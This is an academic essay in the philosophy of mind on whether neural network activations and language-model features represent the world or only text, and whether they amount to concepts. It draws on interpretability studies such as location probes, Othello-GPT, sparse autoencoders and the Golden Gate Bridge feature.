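Activations in a language model correlate with the words in the prompt, with the things those words refer to, and with the sort of person who writes that way. A theory of content has to determine which of these, if any, the activations represent. It also has to allow for error, because a state that could not be wrong would not represent anything as being the case.

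Millière and Buckner use a frog to illustrate the difficulty about error. Flies cause a certain state in the frog's brain, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state represents whatever causes it, its content is *fly or bee*, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. The usual remedy is to appeal to function. Evolution or learning preserved the state because it responded to flies, so its function is to respond to flies, and it misrepresents when a bee causes it.

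Content should also help to explain behaviour. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon summarise John Krakauer and William Ramsey's argument that neuroscientists could replace talk of representations with talk of "causal mediators" and explain just as much. The same challenge applies to networks. If it fully explains a network's behaviour to say that the word "Tokyo" causes an activation that makes the word "Japan" more likely, nobody needs to add that the activation is about a city.

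### A state that varies with a city's location

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in the activations of Llama-2, a set of language models trained only on text, that correspond to places' map coordinates. Goldstein and Levinstein use this result in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) to argue that language models represent the world. Suppose, for simplicity, that one direction gives a score of 140 when the prompt mentions Tokyo, 21 for Warsaw and 2 for Paris, roughly the cities' longitudes in degrees east. Does the state that scores 140 represent Tokyo as being at that longitude?

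Informational theories start from links like the one between smoke and fire. On Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that p if the probability of p, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Some later writers require only that the state make p more probable. The score easily meets this weaker condition, since anyone who knows that it is 140 can make a good guess at where the city is. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that, if representing is a matter of carrying information, no special barrier keeps language models from representing the world.

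However, the same score also indicates that the prompt contains the word "Tokyo", and that words such as "Japan" and "yen" are likely to follow. The definition gives no reason to say that the score represents the city rather than the word. It also makes error hard to explain. Suppose the prompt is about Birmingham in Alabama, whose longitude is about −87, but the score is −2, which is right for Birmingham in England. This looks like a mistake, but on a purely informational theory a score of −2 may just indicate that the text mentions one Birmingham or the other. Dretske's solution was to fix a state's content by the information it carries by the end of a learning period, so that the state can misrepresent things afterwards. For a network, this makes the content depend on training.

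Critics also object that the model has had no contact with Tokyo. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a long causal chain connects the two, since the city affects what people write and what they write affects the model. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a difficulty with this answer. People so often write about things that are absent, merely possible or fictional that a word is a poor sign that the thing it stands for is present. This doubt is stronger for objects like coconuts than for the locations of cities. A text that mentions a coconut is seldom written near one, but Tokyo's location is fixed and affects train times, weather reports and travel stories.

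A model may never use the information about a city's position in its activations, even if a researcher can reliably read it off them. Chen and colleagues tested whether two language models use this information, in a 2023 experiment that Williams describes. They moved the models' activations along the location directions while the models completed sentences saying which country a city is in. Moving the activations away from the correct position made the answers markedly worse, and moving them closer improved the answers slightly. So the location score affects the output in those models.

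### The grounding problem and the role of training

In 1990, Stevan Harnad raised the best-known version of the worry about contact with the world, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols, not to the things they stand for. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. The octopus can send the word "coconut" at the right moments, but it seems to have no way of referring to coconuts.

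Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a network that computes with vectors could escape the same circle. They distinguish several uses of "grounding", including links between words and sensory experience, links between words, and the common ground that speakers establish in conversation. They argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, bears on the problem. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations, but that only links one representation to another and does not explain why the sensory ones are about anything. Adding a camera does not solve the problem by itself either, since a model that receives images may represent only patterns of pixels. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem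 remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain, and evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying this information helped the system. This is a teleological theory because it explains content by function. To apply it to the city score, we have to ask what training rewarded.

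A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pre-training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. "Warsaw" is then the wrong answer if the model's task is to name the capital, but still the right one if its task is to predict text. Williams argues that pre-training gives a model the task of predicting text, because it never penalises a probable continuation for being false.

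Developers of chatbots usually train the model further on human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward for the language model. When an answer puts Tokyo in China, people tend to reject it because it is false. Williams concludes that this kind of training can select internal states for their contribution to true answers, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière. If it selects the city score for that reason, the score has the function of tracking where the city is, and a score of −2 for Birmingham, Alabama, is an error.

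The argument still needs evidence that later training preserves the city score, which presumably forms during pre-training, because it leads to accurate answers. The experiment by Chen and colleagues cannot provide this evidence, because their two models had no training on human judgments. Raters also reward answers they believe, which may be false. This hardly matters for the longitude of Tokyo, but on obscure subjects training may select states that track opinion instead of fact.

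Goldstein and Levinstein think prediction alone could give a state the function of tracking the world, because tracking the world is a good means of predicting text about it. The frog example supports their view. Natural selection rewards reproduction, but the frog's state is about flies, because catching flies keeps frogs alive long enough to reproduce. So a state can serve a goal without being about that goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively accept this view of prediction and find it most plausible in closed domains such as board games.

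Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello. They report that Li's team could tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the team changed the activations for a square, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. But Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are a kind of language, in which only some sequences of moves are grammatical. The board underlies the lists of moves, so a model that tracks it may still be tracking only a pattern in its text. Othello-GPT is therefore better evidence that prediction can select states with a function than that it can select states about cities.

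The conditions on representation may also be too easy to meet. A reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper mentions simple industrial controllers, whose internal states engineers also select because they guide successful behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, but say that language models meet them to a higher degree. This reply fits the evidence, but it means that the question of whether a network has content may not always have a yes-or-no answer.

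### When a correspondence is more than a coincidence

Structural theories concern the relations among many states. A map represents a city partly because relations among its marks match relations among the streets. In the same way, the scores 2, 21 and 140 put Paris, Warsaw and Tokyo in the right order from west to east, with the right gaps between them. Similarly, cells in a rat's hippocampus respond to particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of navigation, rats may use this pattern to plan routes.

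Williams argues that a match of this kind is not enough for content, because matches are easy to find. Distances between states of a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A match can also be a side effect of a different match. People probably mention neighbouring cities together more often than distant ones, so the statistics of text already resemble a map. If a model's activations mirror those statistics, they will mirror the map too, even if only the statistics matter to how the model works.

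For Williams, a correspondence gives states content only if the system exploits it, which requires later processing to respond to the relations between the states. Neurons differ slightly in colour, for example, and their colours might happen to match something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to these differences. Williams cites a study by Merullo and colleagues of how a language model answers questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the model added a vector that changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector where the model would otherwise have answered "China", its answer moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the mechanism must be more complicated, but the result suggests that models can use a relation between vectors.

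The model's success must also depend on how good the correspondence is, and training determines what counts as success. Williams therefore does not accept the experiment by Chen and colleagues as proof of content about the world. The researchers counted correct answers, but they should have measured how probable the answers were, because their models had learned only to predict text. They also varied only how well the activations matched geography, without comparing this with how well the activations matched patterns of words.

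Williams proposes a test to compare the two in cases where text and world diverge. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital. For the city score, London and New York might be a suitable pair, if people mention them together much more often than the distance between them would suggest. A researcher could move the model's activations for the two cities closer together, to fit the text, or further apart, to fit the map, and see which change improves the model's performance more. If moving them apart helps more, the model exploits a correspondence with the world.

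### Content about text

If the model did better with the textual arrangement, the city score could still have content. It would represent something like which words tend to occur with "Tokyo", and it could be wrong about that. Whether network states have any content is therefore an easier question than whether they represent the world, and grammar provides some of the best evidence.

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models track whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers can decode this information from the activations, and when they erase it, the models produce the wrong verb form more often. Millière and Buckner also suggest a test for misrepresentation. When a model wrongly produces a plural verb after a singular subject, a researcher first checks whether the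 activations encode the subject as plural, then shifts them towards singular and changes nothing else. If the model now produces a singular verb, its mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject.

This also partly answers Krakauer and Ramsey. A causal mediator passes an influence along, but calling the state a mediator does not explain why one change to it corrects the mistake. We can explain the correction if the state represented a singular subject as *plural*. As Millière and Buckner stress, the test cannot establish content without a theory of what the state is supposed to track. For grammar, training supplies that standard, since a model that predicts text has to get its verbs right.

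Goldstein and Levinstein go further, arguing that language models represent the world because they satisfy the conditions of every major kind of theory they consider, including informational, causal, structural and teleological ones. For structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3 was given examples of "north" and "east" in small grids of digits and could then apply "south" and "west" correctly. But their evidence comes from different systems, with Othello-GPT used for causal influence, GPT-3 for directions and Llama-2 for locations, and a theory that combines several conditions requires the same state to meet all of them. They also acknowledge work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that models can pass standard tests even when their internal maps of a city are incoherent. The case for content about text is therefore much stronger than the case that the city score represents a location.

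Even a state that represents the world may not do so in human terms. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of these models may be partly or wholly "alien", because their training differs so much from human learning. A state might track something useful for prediction that no human word picks out, in which case a theorist's label such as "longitude" would only approximate its content.

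### Churchland's similarity spaces

Paul Churchland proposed that a state gets its content from its position among all the network's possible states. Matthew Brown, his former student, explains the idea in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, on the Blog of the APA. A network that learns to classify faces as male or female places similar faces close together in its activation space. Typical male faces fall in one region, typical female faces in another, and ambiguous faces near the border. For Churchland, this space is a map of the similarities and differences among faces, and its dense regions are concepts. On this account, the state for Tokyo would get its content from being near the state for Osaka and far from the state for Paris.

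Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this leaves similarity between different networks undefined. Two networks rarely have the same number of units, and a point in a space with two dimensions is neither near to nor far from a point in a space with three. Even if the numbers are equal, the first unit in one network may have a different function from the first unit in the other. Churchland could reply that two dimensions match when they represent the same property, but that would assume the sameness of content he is trying to explain.

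Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in 2000 with a method that does not require matching up the units. They give two networks the same inputs and, within each network, measure the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs. They then correlate the two lists of distances. Suppose network A has two units and produces (0, 0) for red, (1, 0) for orange and (4, 3) for blue. Network B has three units and produces (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 8) for the same colors.

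| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1 | 2 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 10 |
| Orange and blue | 4.24 | 8.49 |

Nobody can compare the vectors unit by unit, but every distance in B is twice the corresponding distance in A, so the two sets of distances correlate perfectly. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort colours into categories, varying the coding of the inputs and the number of units between input and output. The networks still arranged the colours similarly.

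The method answers the objection that similarity is undefined, but it does not give Churchland a complete theory of content. One network could arrange colours in the same pattern that another uses for musical notes, and the pattern alone would not determine which network represents colours. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by giving their networks the same inputs, so the inputs, rather than the pattern, link the states to colours. Distance may also be the wrong thing to measure, as it turned out to be in Chrisley's mapping network. Churchland's account therefore needs the condition Williams places on any structural theory, that the system must use the relations in question.

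### Content that is only "as if"

All these theories assume that a part of a system can have content, which McDowell denies. In a 1994 paper on perceptual experience, he grants that a frog is in touch with its surroundings and can literally perceive a fly, but he holds that the parts of its nervous system only receive and send signals. Scientists describe these parts as though they were informing one another about the environment, and McDowell considers this useful, perhaps indispensable, but not literally true. If he is right, the city score has only "as if" content, and any real content would have to belong to the whole system.

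The best reply is that the supposed metaphor supports predictions. Saying that an activation represents a singular subject as plural lets us predict which change will correct the verb, and literal descriptions earn acceptance through predictions of this kind. McDowell could agree that such descriptions are useful and still deny that the state itself understands anything. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that internal states can be about things, not that language models understand anything. The disagreement is therefore about whether content requires a subject who understands it, which the experiments do not address.

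John Searle reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He distinguished a thirsty person, who really wants water, from a dry lawn, which only behaves as if it did. According to his connection principle, an unconscious state has genuine content only if it could in principle become conscious. The city score presumably could not, unless the network can be conscious. However, calling a lawn thirsty adds nothing to saying that it needs water, whereas knowing what an activation represents helps predict the effects of changing it. A further objection is that the principle denies content to Marr's zero-crossings and to the unconscious rules of grammar. Searle accepted this and regarded such processes as mere neurophysiology. His principle would also rule out Tye's project of explaining consciousness in terms of content, because it makes content depend on consciousness.

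### Deep learning without representations

In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) reject the idea that networks encode representations of external things. They trace this idea to the comparison of the mind with a Turing machine, an abstract computer whose symbols mean whatever its programmer decides. They argue that nobody has broken a network's activity down into operations on such symbols. An engineer can reuse a layer's activations for an image in another task, but they say this makes the activations representations only for the engineer. They add that the activations belong to one particular image, not to a general property.

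Beckmann and colleagues prefer to describe networks with ideas from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view. They compare training to the way past experiences settle into habits. On their account, someone who imagines a red object reactivates part of the process by which she sees things as red, rather than looking up a stored symbol for red. They find a parallel in DeepDream, a technique that alters random noise until a trained image classifier responds strongly to it, producing a picture from what the classifier learned about recognising things.

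This criticism works against symbols that a programmer assigns, but none of the theories above requires them. An activation vector does belong to one image, but a direction gives every image a score, as in the fire-engine example, so it can correspond to a general property. Experiments that change activations also show that later layers use the information, whether or not an engineer does. Beckmann and colleagues set aside the question of whether an external world exists in order to describe experience as it is lived. Their method therefore rules out asking whether a state matches the external world. That is a reason to leave the question of content aside, but it doesn't show that network states have no content.

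### What a language model represents for its users

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats language models the way philosophers of science treat maps and scientific models. Norms of appropriate use determine what a map or model represents, so a map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if a tourist tries to find her way around Brussels with it. Ruyant argues that, by this standard, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define by selecting data and training the model for particular uses. Ruyant regards a conversation with a chatbot as a fiction about how such a conversation might go, in which the user's imagination supplies any connection with the world.

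Ruyant gives several reasons to think that language models do not represent the world directly. They learn from texts, and their makers call them models of language. They also process tokens, which are pieces of text, and many tokens do not stand for anything in the world. For example, some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired".

These arguments concern what people may infer from a model's inputs and outputs. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what its internal states represent in the model's own processing, and the answer could be different. Scientists can use a mouse as a model of human patients even though cells in its hippocampus represent places in its cage. Fragmentary tokens don't rule out internal content either, because a model combines information from several tokens as it processes a text. Gurnee and Tegmark read a city's location from the activations at the last token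 of its name, where the model can already have combined the pieces. Ruyant also denies that language models have the function of tracking truth, but includes factual constraints among the norms that define an appropriate text. If a chatbot's makers train it to meet those constraints, some of its states may acquire the function of tracking facts.

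## Features in trained networks and whether they are concepts

A network could represent a bridge without having the concept *bridge*, just as a person's visual system can represent zero-crossings without the person having that concept. Recent debate about whether networks have concepts is mostly about features, which are directions in the activations, like the one for red in the fire-engine example. Some researchers describe features as the concepts a network has learned. To judge that description, we need to know how researchers find features and what their tests establish.

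### More features than units

Researchers commonly treat an activation vector as roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

*x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ*

Here *x* is the activation vector and *b* is a constant vector. Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature for the current input. For any input, most of the *a*'s are close to zero. For example, a sentence about the Matterhorn might activate the features for mountains and tall things, but not the one for tax law.

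If all the directions had to be at right angles, a layer of 1,000 units could hold only 1,000 features. A language model has to deal with far more people, places and topics than that. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain how it might do so through superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by letting the features' directions overlap. They treat superposition as a working hypothesis that later research may overturn.

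For example, suppose two units have to store three features, *bridge*, *poem* and *tax*, along directions 120 degrees apart, with bridge at (1, 0), poem at (−0.5, 0.87) and tax at (−0.5, −0.87). The table gives the activation vector for each of three inputs and its score along each direction.

| Features present | Activation vector | Bridge score | Poem score | Tax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
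| Bridge and poem | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Bridge, poem and tax | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks set negative scores to zero before passing them on, which lets the next layer recover the first input exactly. It recovers the correct two features of the second input, but at half strength. In the third input, the features cancel out, so the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. This is plausible for text, since a passage about bridges, for example, rarely also discusses tax. Larger layers have less interference because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

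If superposition is real, researchers cannot find features by inspecting units one at a time. In the example, the first unit's activation changes with all three features.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe starts from a label a researcher has chosen. To look for a *politician* feature, the researcher collects texts that mention politicians and texts that do not, and records the network's activation vector *x* at one layer for each. A simple classifier then learns a direction *w* and a constant *b* such that *w·x + b* is positive for the first group and negative for the second. If this works on new texts, the layer carries information that distinguishes the two groups, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The network may not use that information, however. The label may also be wrong. For example, if the contrasting texts are all about rivers and furniture, the probe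 may have found a direction for people in general.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and large numbers in the list, so most of the numbers end up at zero. The list supplies the *a*'s in the weighted sum, and the autoencoder's weights supply the *d*'s. Researchers name each feature after reading the texts for which its number is high. A good reconstruction shows that the activations can be divided up in this way, but the original network's processing may divide them differently.

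Steering tests what a feature does. A researcher raises or lowers the feature's strength while the network runs and watches how the output changes. If raising the *politician* feature makes a model write about politicians, the feature influences the output in a way that matches its label. However, researchers often push a feature well beyond its normal range, where its effect may differ from its ordinary role.

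### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found it in the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and described it in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained three sparse autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one piece of text, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

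The researchers tested the feature's specificity, meaning whether the Golden Gate Bridge is present when the feature is active, by having another model rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and other San Francisco sights. To test the feature's causal effect, they fixed it at ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

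Sensitivity, meaning whether the feature is active whenever the bridge is present, was harder to measure because nobody has an unbiased sample of everything people might write about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check, using the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. This feature had the highest average activation in each. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The feature could still miss many unusual descriptions. The researchers had also chosen it because it was easy to interpret, so it is weak evidence about the typical feature.

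Later work found problems with sparse autoencoders. Beckmann and Queloz list several, including features that do not carry over to new data and features that researchers misinterpret. One feature may also split into several narrower ones, or a specific feature may absorb some of the cases that a general one should cover. Thomas Heap and colleagues obtained interpretable features from language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so an interpretable feature is not by itself evidence that a network has learned a concept. Other researchers have proposed remedies for several of these problems.

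It is also unclear how often researchers need autoencoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B adds two numbers, and reports that ordinary units carry the same types of feature that earlier work found in Claude with a learned dictionary. One unit tracks the last digit of the sum. In Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, no unit in earlier layers had activity that correlated above 0.3 with that of the feature being tested, for 82 per cent of sampled features. The two results are compatible because they concern different models and kinds of feature. But the features a researcher finds depend partly on the method and the size of the dictionary. If features were the same thing as concepts, the number of concepts in a model would depend on these choices too.

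### One feature for many descriptions

Beckmann and Queloz argue that features do for a language model much of what concepts do for people. Texts refer to the Golden Gate Bridge as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", as an orange bridge in California, and by its name in hundreds of languages. A model that treated these as unrelated would predict the next word poorly. Training therefore rewards a model for connecting them to one internal state, and for distinguishing this bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge wherever the difference affects the next word. A concept likewise lets a person recognise the same thing under many descriptions.

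Some features respond to things that have little in common on the surface. Templeton and colleagues found one that was active when a misspelled variable name broke a program, in three programming languages, but not for the same misspelling in ordinary English. It was also active for division by zero. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, Claude reported an error in a correct program. When they decreased it, Claude predicted the output a faulty program would have produced without the fault. *Error in code* describes the feature better than any list of words would.

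Features also activate one another, which matters for accounts like Crane's that tie concepts to inference. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, discuss an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt did not name a disease, but the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. The features thus linked the evidence to the conclusion, much as the concept of the disease does in a doctor's reasoning.

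This is good evidence that features play a role similar to that of human concepts, and Beckmann and Queloz claim only that features are "functionally analogous" to human concepts in relevant respects. Unless having a feature that plays this role is enough for possessing a concept, the analogy does not show that the model possesses one.

### Abstraction in image networks

Empiricist philosophers such as John Locke held that people form general ideas by noticing what things have in common and leaving out the differences. They did not explain how the mind leaves out the differences. Cameron Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks, which are mainly used for images, supply a mechanism. Buckner's overview *Deep Learning* describes three operations these networks repeat from layer to layer.

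In convolution, a small filter passes over the image and gives a high value wherever it meets a certain pattern, such as a vertical line. Rectification then removes values below a threshold, so only clear matches remain. Finally, a max-pooling unit receives the results of several filters for the same area and passes on only the highest. If the vertical filter gives 0.9 and the horizontal filter 0.1, the pooling unit passes on 0.9. It passes on the same value if the line is horizontal and the values are reversed, so its output indicates a line but not its direction. The next layer can combine lines into angles in the same way, and later layers can respond to whole objects in many positions.

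Buckner considers this a particular kind of abstraction and an important part of general intelligence. It makes the empiricist account more credible, because the network can ignore a line's direction without first being given a general idea of a line. But it explains only how a network comes to treat different inputs alike, and someone with a demanding standard for concepts will require more than that.

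### Concept inference in language models

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested whether language models can get from a description to a concept. They used a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to produce the word "moon". Each prompt began with example pairs of descriptions and words. Llama 3 70B gave exactly the intended word 79.5 per cent of the time with one example and 89.5 per cent of the time with 24.

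The researchers also checked whether the model was just copying from the prompt. They included an example that paired the test description with a wrong answer, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong answer. As they added correct examples for other words, the model increasingly gave the right word instead.

They then used a method like Laakso and Cottrell's to test whether the similarities among the model's internal vectors kept the same pattern across prompts. The pattern with one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern for 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 with 24 examples. The relations among the vectors became stable once the model had enough context, so although Smolensky's coffee vectors changed with the context, something about the representation of coffee may stay constant.

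These relations also resembled human judgments. On a standard test of word similarity, they correlated with people's ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. In another test, people saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. The model's vectors predicted 52 per cent of their choices, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The fixed vectors predicted 43 per cent, and a version with a separate vector for each sense of a word predicted 50 per cent.

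Xu and colleagues conclude that predicting text alone can produce human-like conceptual representations. Their results are good evidence that the model organises things much as people do, but weaker evidence that it has the concepts, because a table of fixed vectors also predicts human judgments better than chance, and nobody thinks the table has concepts. The reverse dictionary task is more persuasive evidence that the model has concepts, because it has to combine the words of a description it may not have seen before.

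### Similarity without identity

Edmund Husserl objected to the empiricist theory of abstraction in his *Logical Investigations*. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another. To form the concept *red*, a thinker has to group things by the right respect. If that respect is explained as a further similarity, then this similarity also needs explaining, and so on without end. If the respect is instead explained as having the same colour, the explanation relies on the sameness it was meant to explain. Jerry Fodor later argued along similar lines that similarity of content presupposes identity of content.

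If convolutional networks abstract in the empiricist way, the objection seems to apply to them too. They could group similar things but could not represent something as the same thing encountered before. They would lack what the philosopher W. V. Quine called the "apparatus of identity and quantification", which includes the means to represent that this is the dog from yesterday, that there are two dogs, or that every dog barks. On this view, a network needs such an apparatus, perhaps as an added symbolic system, before it has concepts or represents objects.

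The regress threatens a network less than it threatens Husserl's thinker. A network does not have to notice or represent the respect in which two images are alike. Its weights make it respond to both, and after training the weights are the same for every image. We can therefore explain why it groups red things together without assuming that it already has the concept *red*.

The point about objects is harder to answer. In the pooling example, a vertical and a horizontal line that each score 0.9 would together produce the same output as either one alone. A network built from such units may detect that an image contains something doglike without representing how many dogs there are, or whether one of them appeared in an earlier image. Chrisley's mapping network had a similar difficulty with cells that had the same digits. But this limits only some concepts, since others, such as *red* and *water*,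 do not divide the world into countable things. The argument also has little bearing on language models, which learn from text full of pronouns, plurals and number words.

### Concepts in single units

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) holds that a part of a network represents a learned concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes how the network handles the concept. Many researchers believe that single units meet these conditions, but Freiesleben finds the empirical evidence weak.

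Some of the evidence comes from network dissection, a method that compares the part of an image where a channel of the network is most active with the part that a person has marked as, say, an aeroplane. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 33 per cent. The best examples in the original study reached about 30 per cent. The researchers counted anything above 4 per cent as a match, which for two 100-pixel regions takes an overlap of only about eight pixels. In one network, 37 channels matched "aeroplane". In a follow-up study, researchers removed units associated with a class, and performance on that class usually fell by only around 8 per cent, though in one case it fell by 50 per cent.

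Freiesleben considers the evidence mixed on whether networks learn human concepts at all. Engineers can reuse much of a trained network for a new task, so the network must have learned something general. But noise too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggests that such errors often involve patterns that predict the category but that people do not use. For example, a network might recognise sweaters by a texture that nobody has a word for.

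The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a direction across many units, so the criticism of single units does not apply to it. It also does fairly well on both of Freiesleben's conditions, though the evidence on sensitivity is thin. However, removing a part does not always show whether it contributes to an ability, because other parts may make up for the loss. Queloz and Beckmann point out that "the" pre-eclampsia feature is shorthand for a family of features with similar roles, and that a model often has several ways of doing one task. When researchers suppress a component of the small model GPT-2 that copies the right name into a sentence, components in later layers compensate. If a model has the concept of a bridge, it may be more accurate to attribute the concept to the whole model than to any one feature.

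### The labelling problem

Researchers name features using their own concepts, and a name can be wrong even when the feature passes some tests. Freiesleben gives the example of a researcher who looks for a *basketball* direction using pictures in which basketballs are the only orange things. The direction may track *orange* instead. Researchers studying Othello-GPT had a similar problem when they looked for directions for black, white and empty squares and failed to find them. Neel Nanda and colleagues then tried "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, and could read off almost every square correctly. Black and white are natural labels for someone looking at the board, but they didn't match how the network's activations were organised.

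Convenience also affects labels. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to sort features into named groups for diagrams of another model's processing. Under its instructions, the language model must choose names that make the diagram easy to read and must not create groups for grammatical patterns. This is sensible for a diagram, but every group will then have a label like *Texas* or *capital city*, even if the diagrammed model's answer depends heavily on sentence structure.

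Better methods may fix wrong labels, but even a correct label would not show whether the model has the concept. Similarly, "red29" correctly describes the woman's experience of the paint chip, although she lacks the concept red29.

A small arithmetic network illustrates the gap between features and concepts. As Beckmann and Queloz describe, Nanda and colleagues trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to combine the angles using their sines and cosines, a description the researchers checked by intervening on the network. "Cosine" is therefore an accurate label for some of its activations, but there is no reason to think that the network has the concept *cosine*, which it would need to think about triangles or waves.

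Finding a feature for F-ness shows at most that the model has a state about Fs. Whether that state is conceptual depends on whether the abilities the model needs to be in it are enough for having the concept.

### Choosing a standard

Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, treats "concept" as a theoretical term that researchers can define in different ways. One definition might require only a general capacity to combine representations, which would cover young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. A much richer definition would include everything in Shea's account of human deliberation, such as working memory, control of attention, monitoring of one's own thinking, and simulations that draw on the senses or on a map of one's surroundings. Shea advises researchers to say which set of capacities they mean and what it explains, but does not argue that one definition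 is correct.

In people, these capacities usually occur together, so the choice of definition rarely matters, but it matters more for language models. The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) argues that these models' pattern of successes and failures is unlike that of any natural intelligence, and that the pattern may reveal parts of what we mean by "concept" that earlier research overlooked.

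The weakest standard for having the concept of an F is being able to tell Fs from non-Fs. Claude 3 Sonnet met this standard for the Golden Gate Bridge, which it could recognise in several languages and in pictures. A probe that separates texts about politicians from other texts shows that a researcher's classifier can tell them apart using the model's activations, but the model itself meets the standard only if it treats the two kinds of text differently.

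If the Golden Gate Bridge feature gives Claude the ability to recognise the bridge, Claude could not be in a state where the feature is active without having the concept, so the content of that state is conceptual. The same was true of the woman's experience while the sample chip was in front of her. But this standard is too broad. It would also attribute concepts to the arithmetic network, which can distinguish pairs of numbers that give 13 from pairs that do not, and to a thermostat, which can distinguish a cold room from a warm one.

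Even this standard allows for some nonconceptual content. Queloz and Beckmann describe language models in which one mechanism correctly assesses whether an argument is logically valid, but is outweighed by mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements are. Such a model tends to reject a valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions. To the extent that the model cannot tell valid arguments from invalid ones, it lacks the concept of validity by the weakest standard, yet some of its states appear to track validity.

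An intermediate requirement is that a thinker appreciate the grounds for judging that something is an F. The model in the pre-eclampsia case comes close to meeting it, since its diagnosis depended on the right symptoms and it also represented a rival diagnosis. But the evidence comes from one prompt, and a model could have learned the connections between these symptoms without a general grasp of what counts as evidence for a disease.

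### Giving reasons

The strongest standard requires being able to justify and defend one's judgments. It excludes networks that only sort photographs, but it does not automatically exclude language models, which give reasons fluently. Whether language models meet it depends on how those reasons relate to the judgments they are supposed to support.

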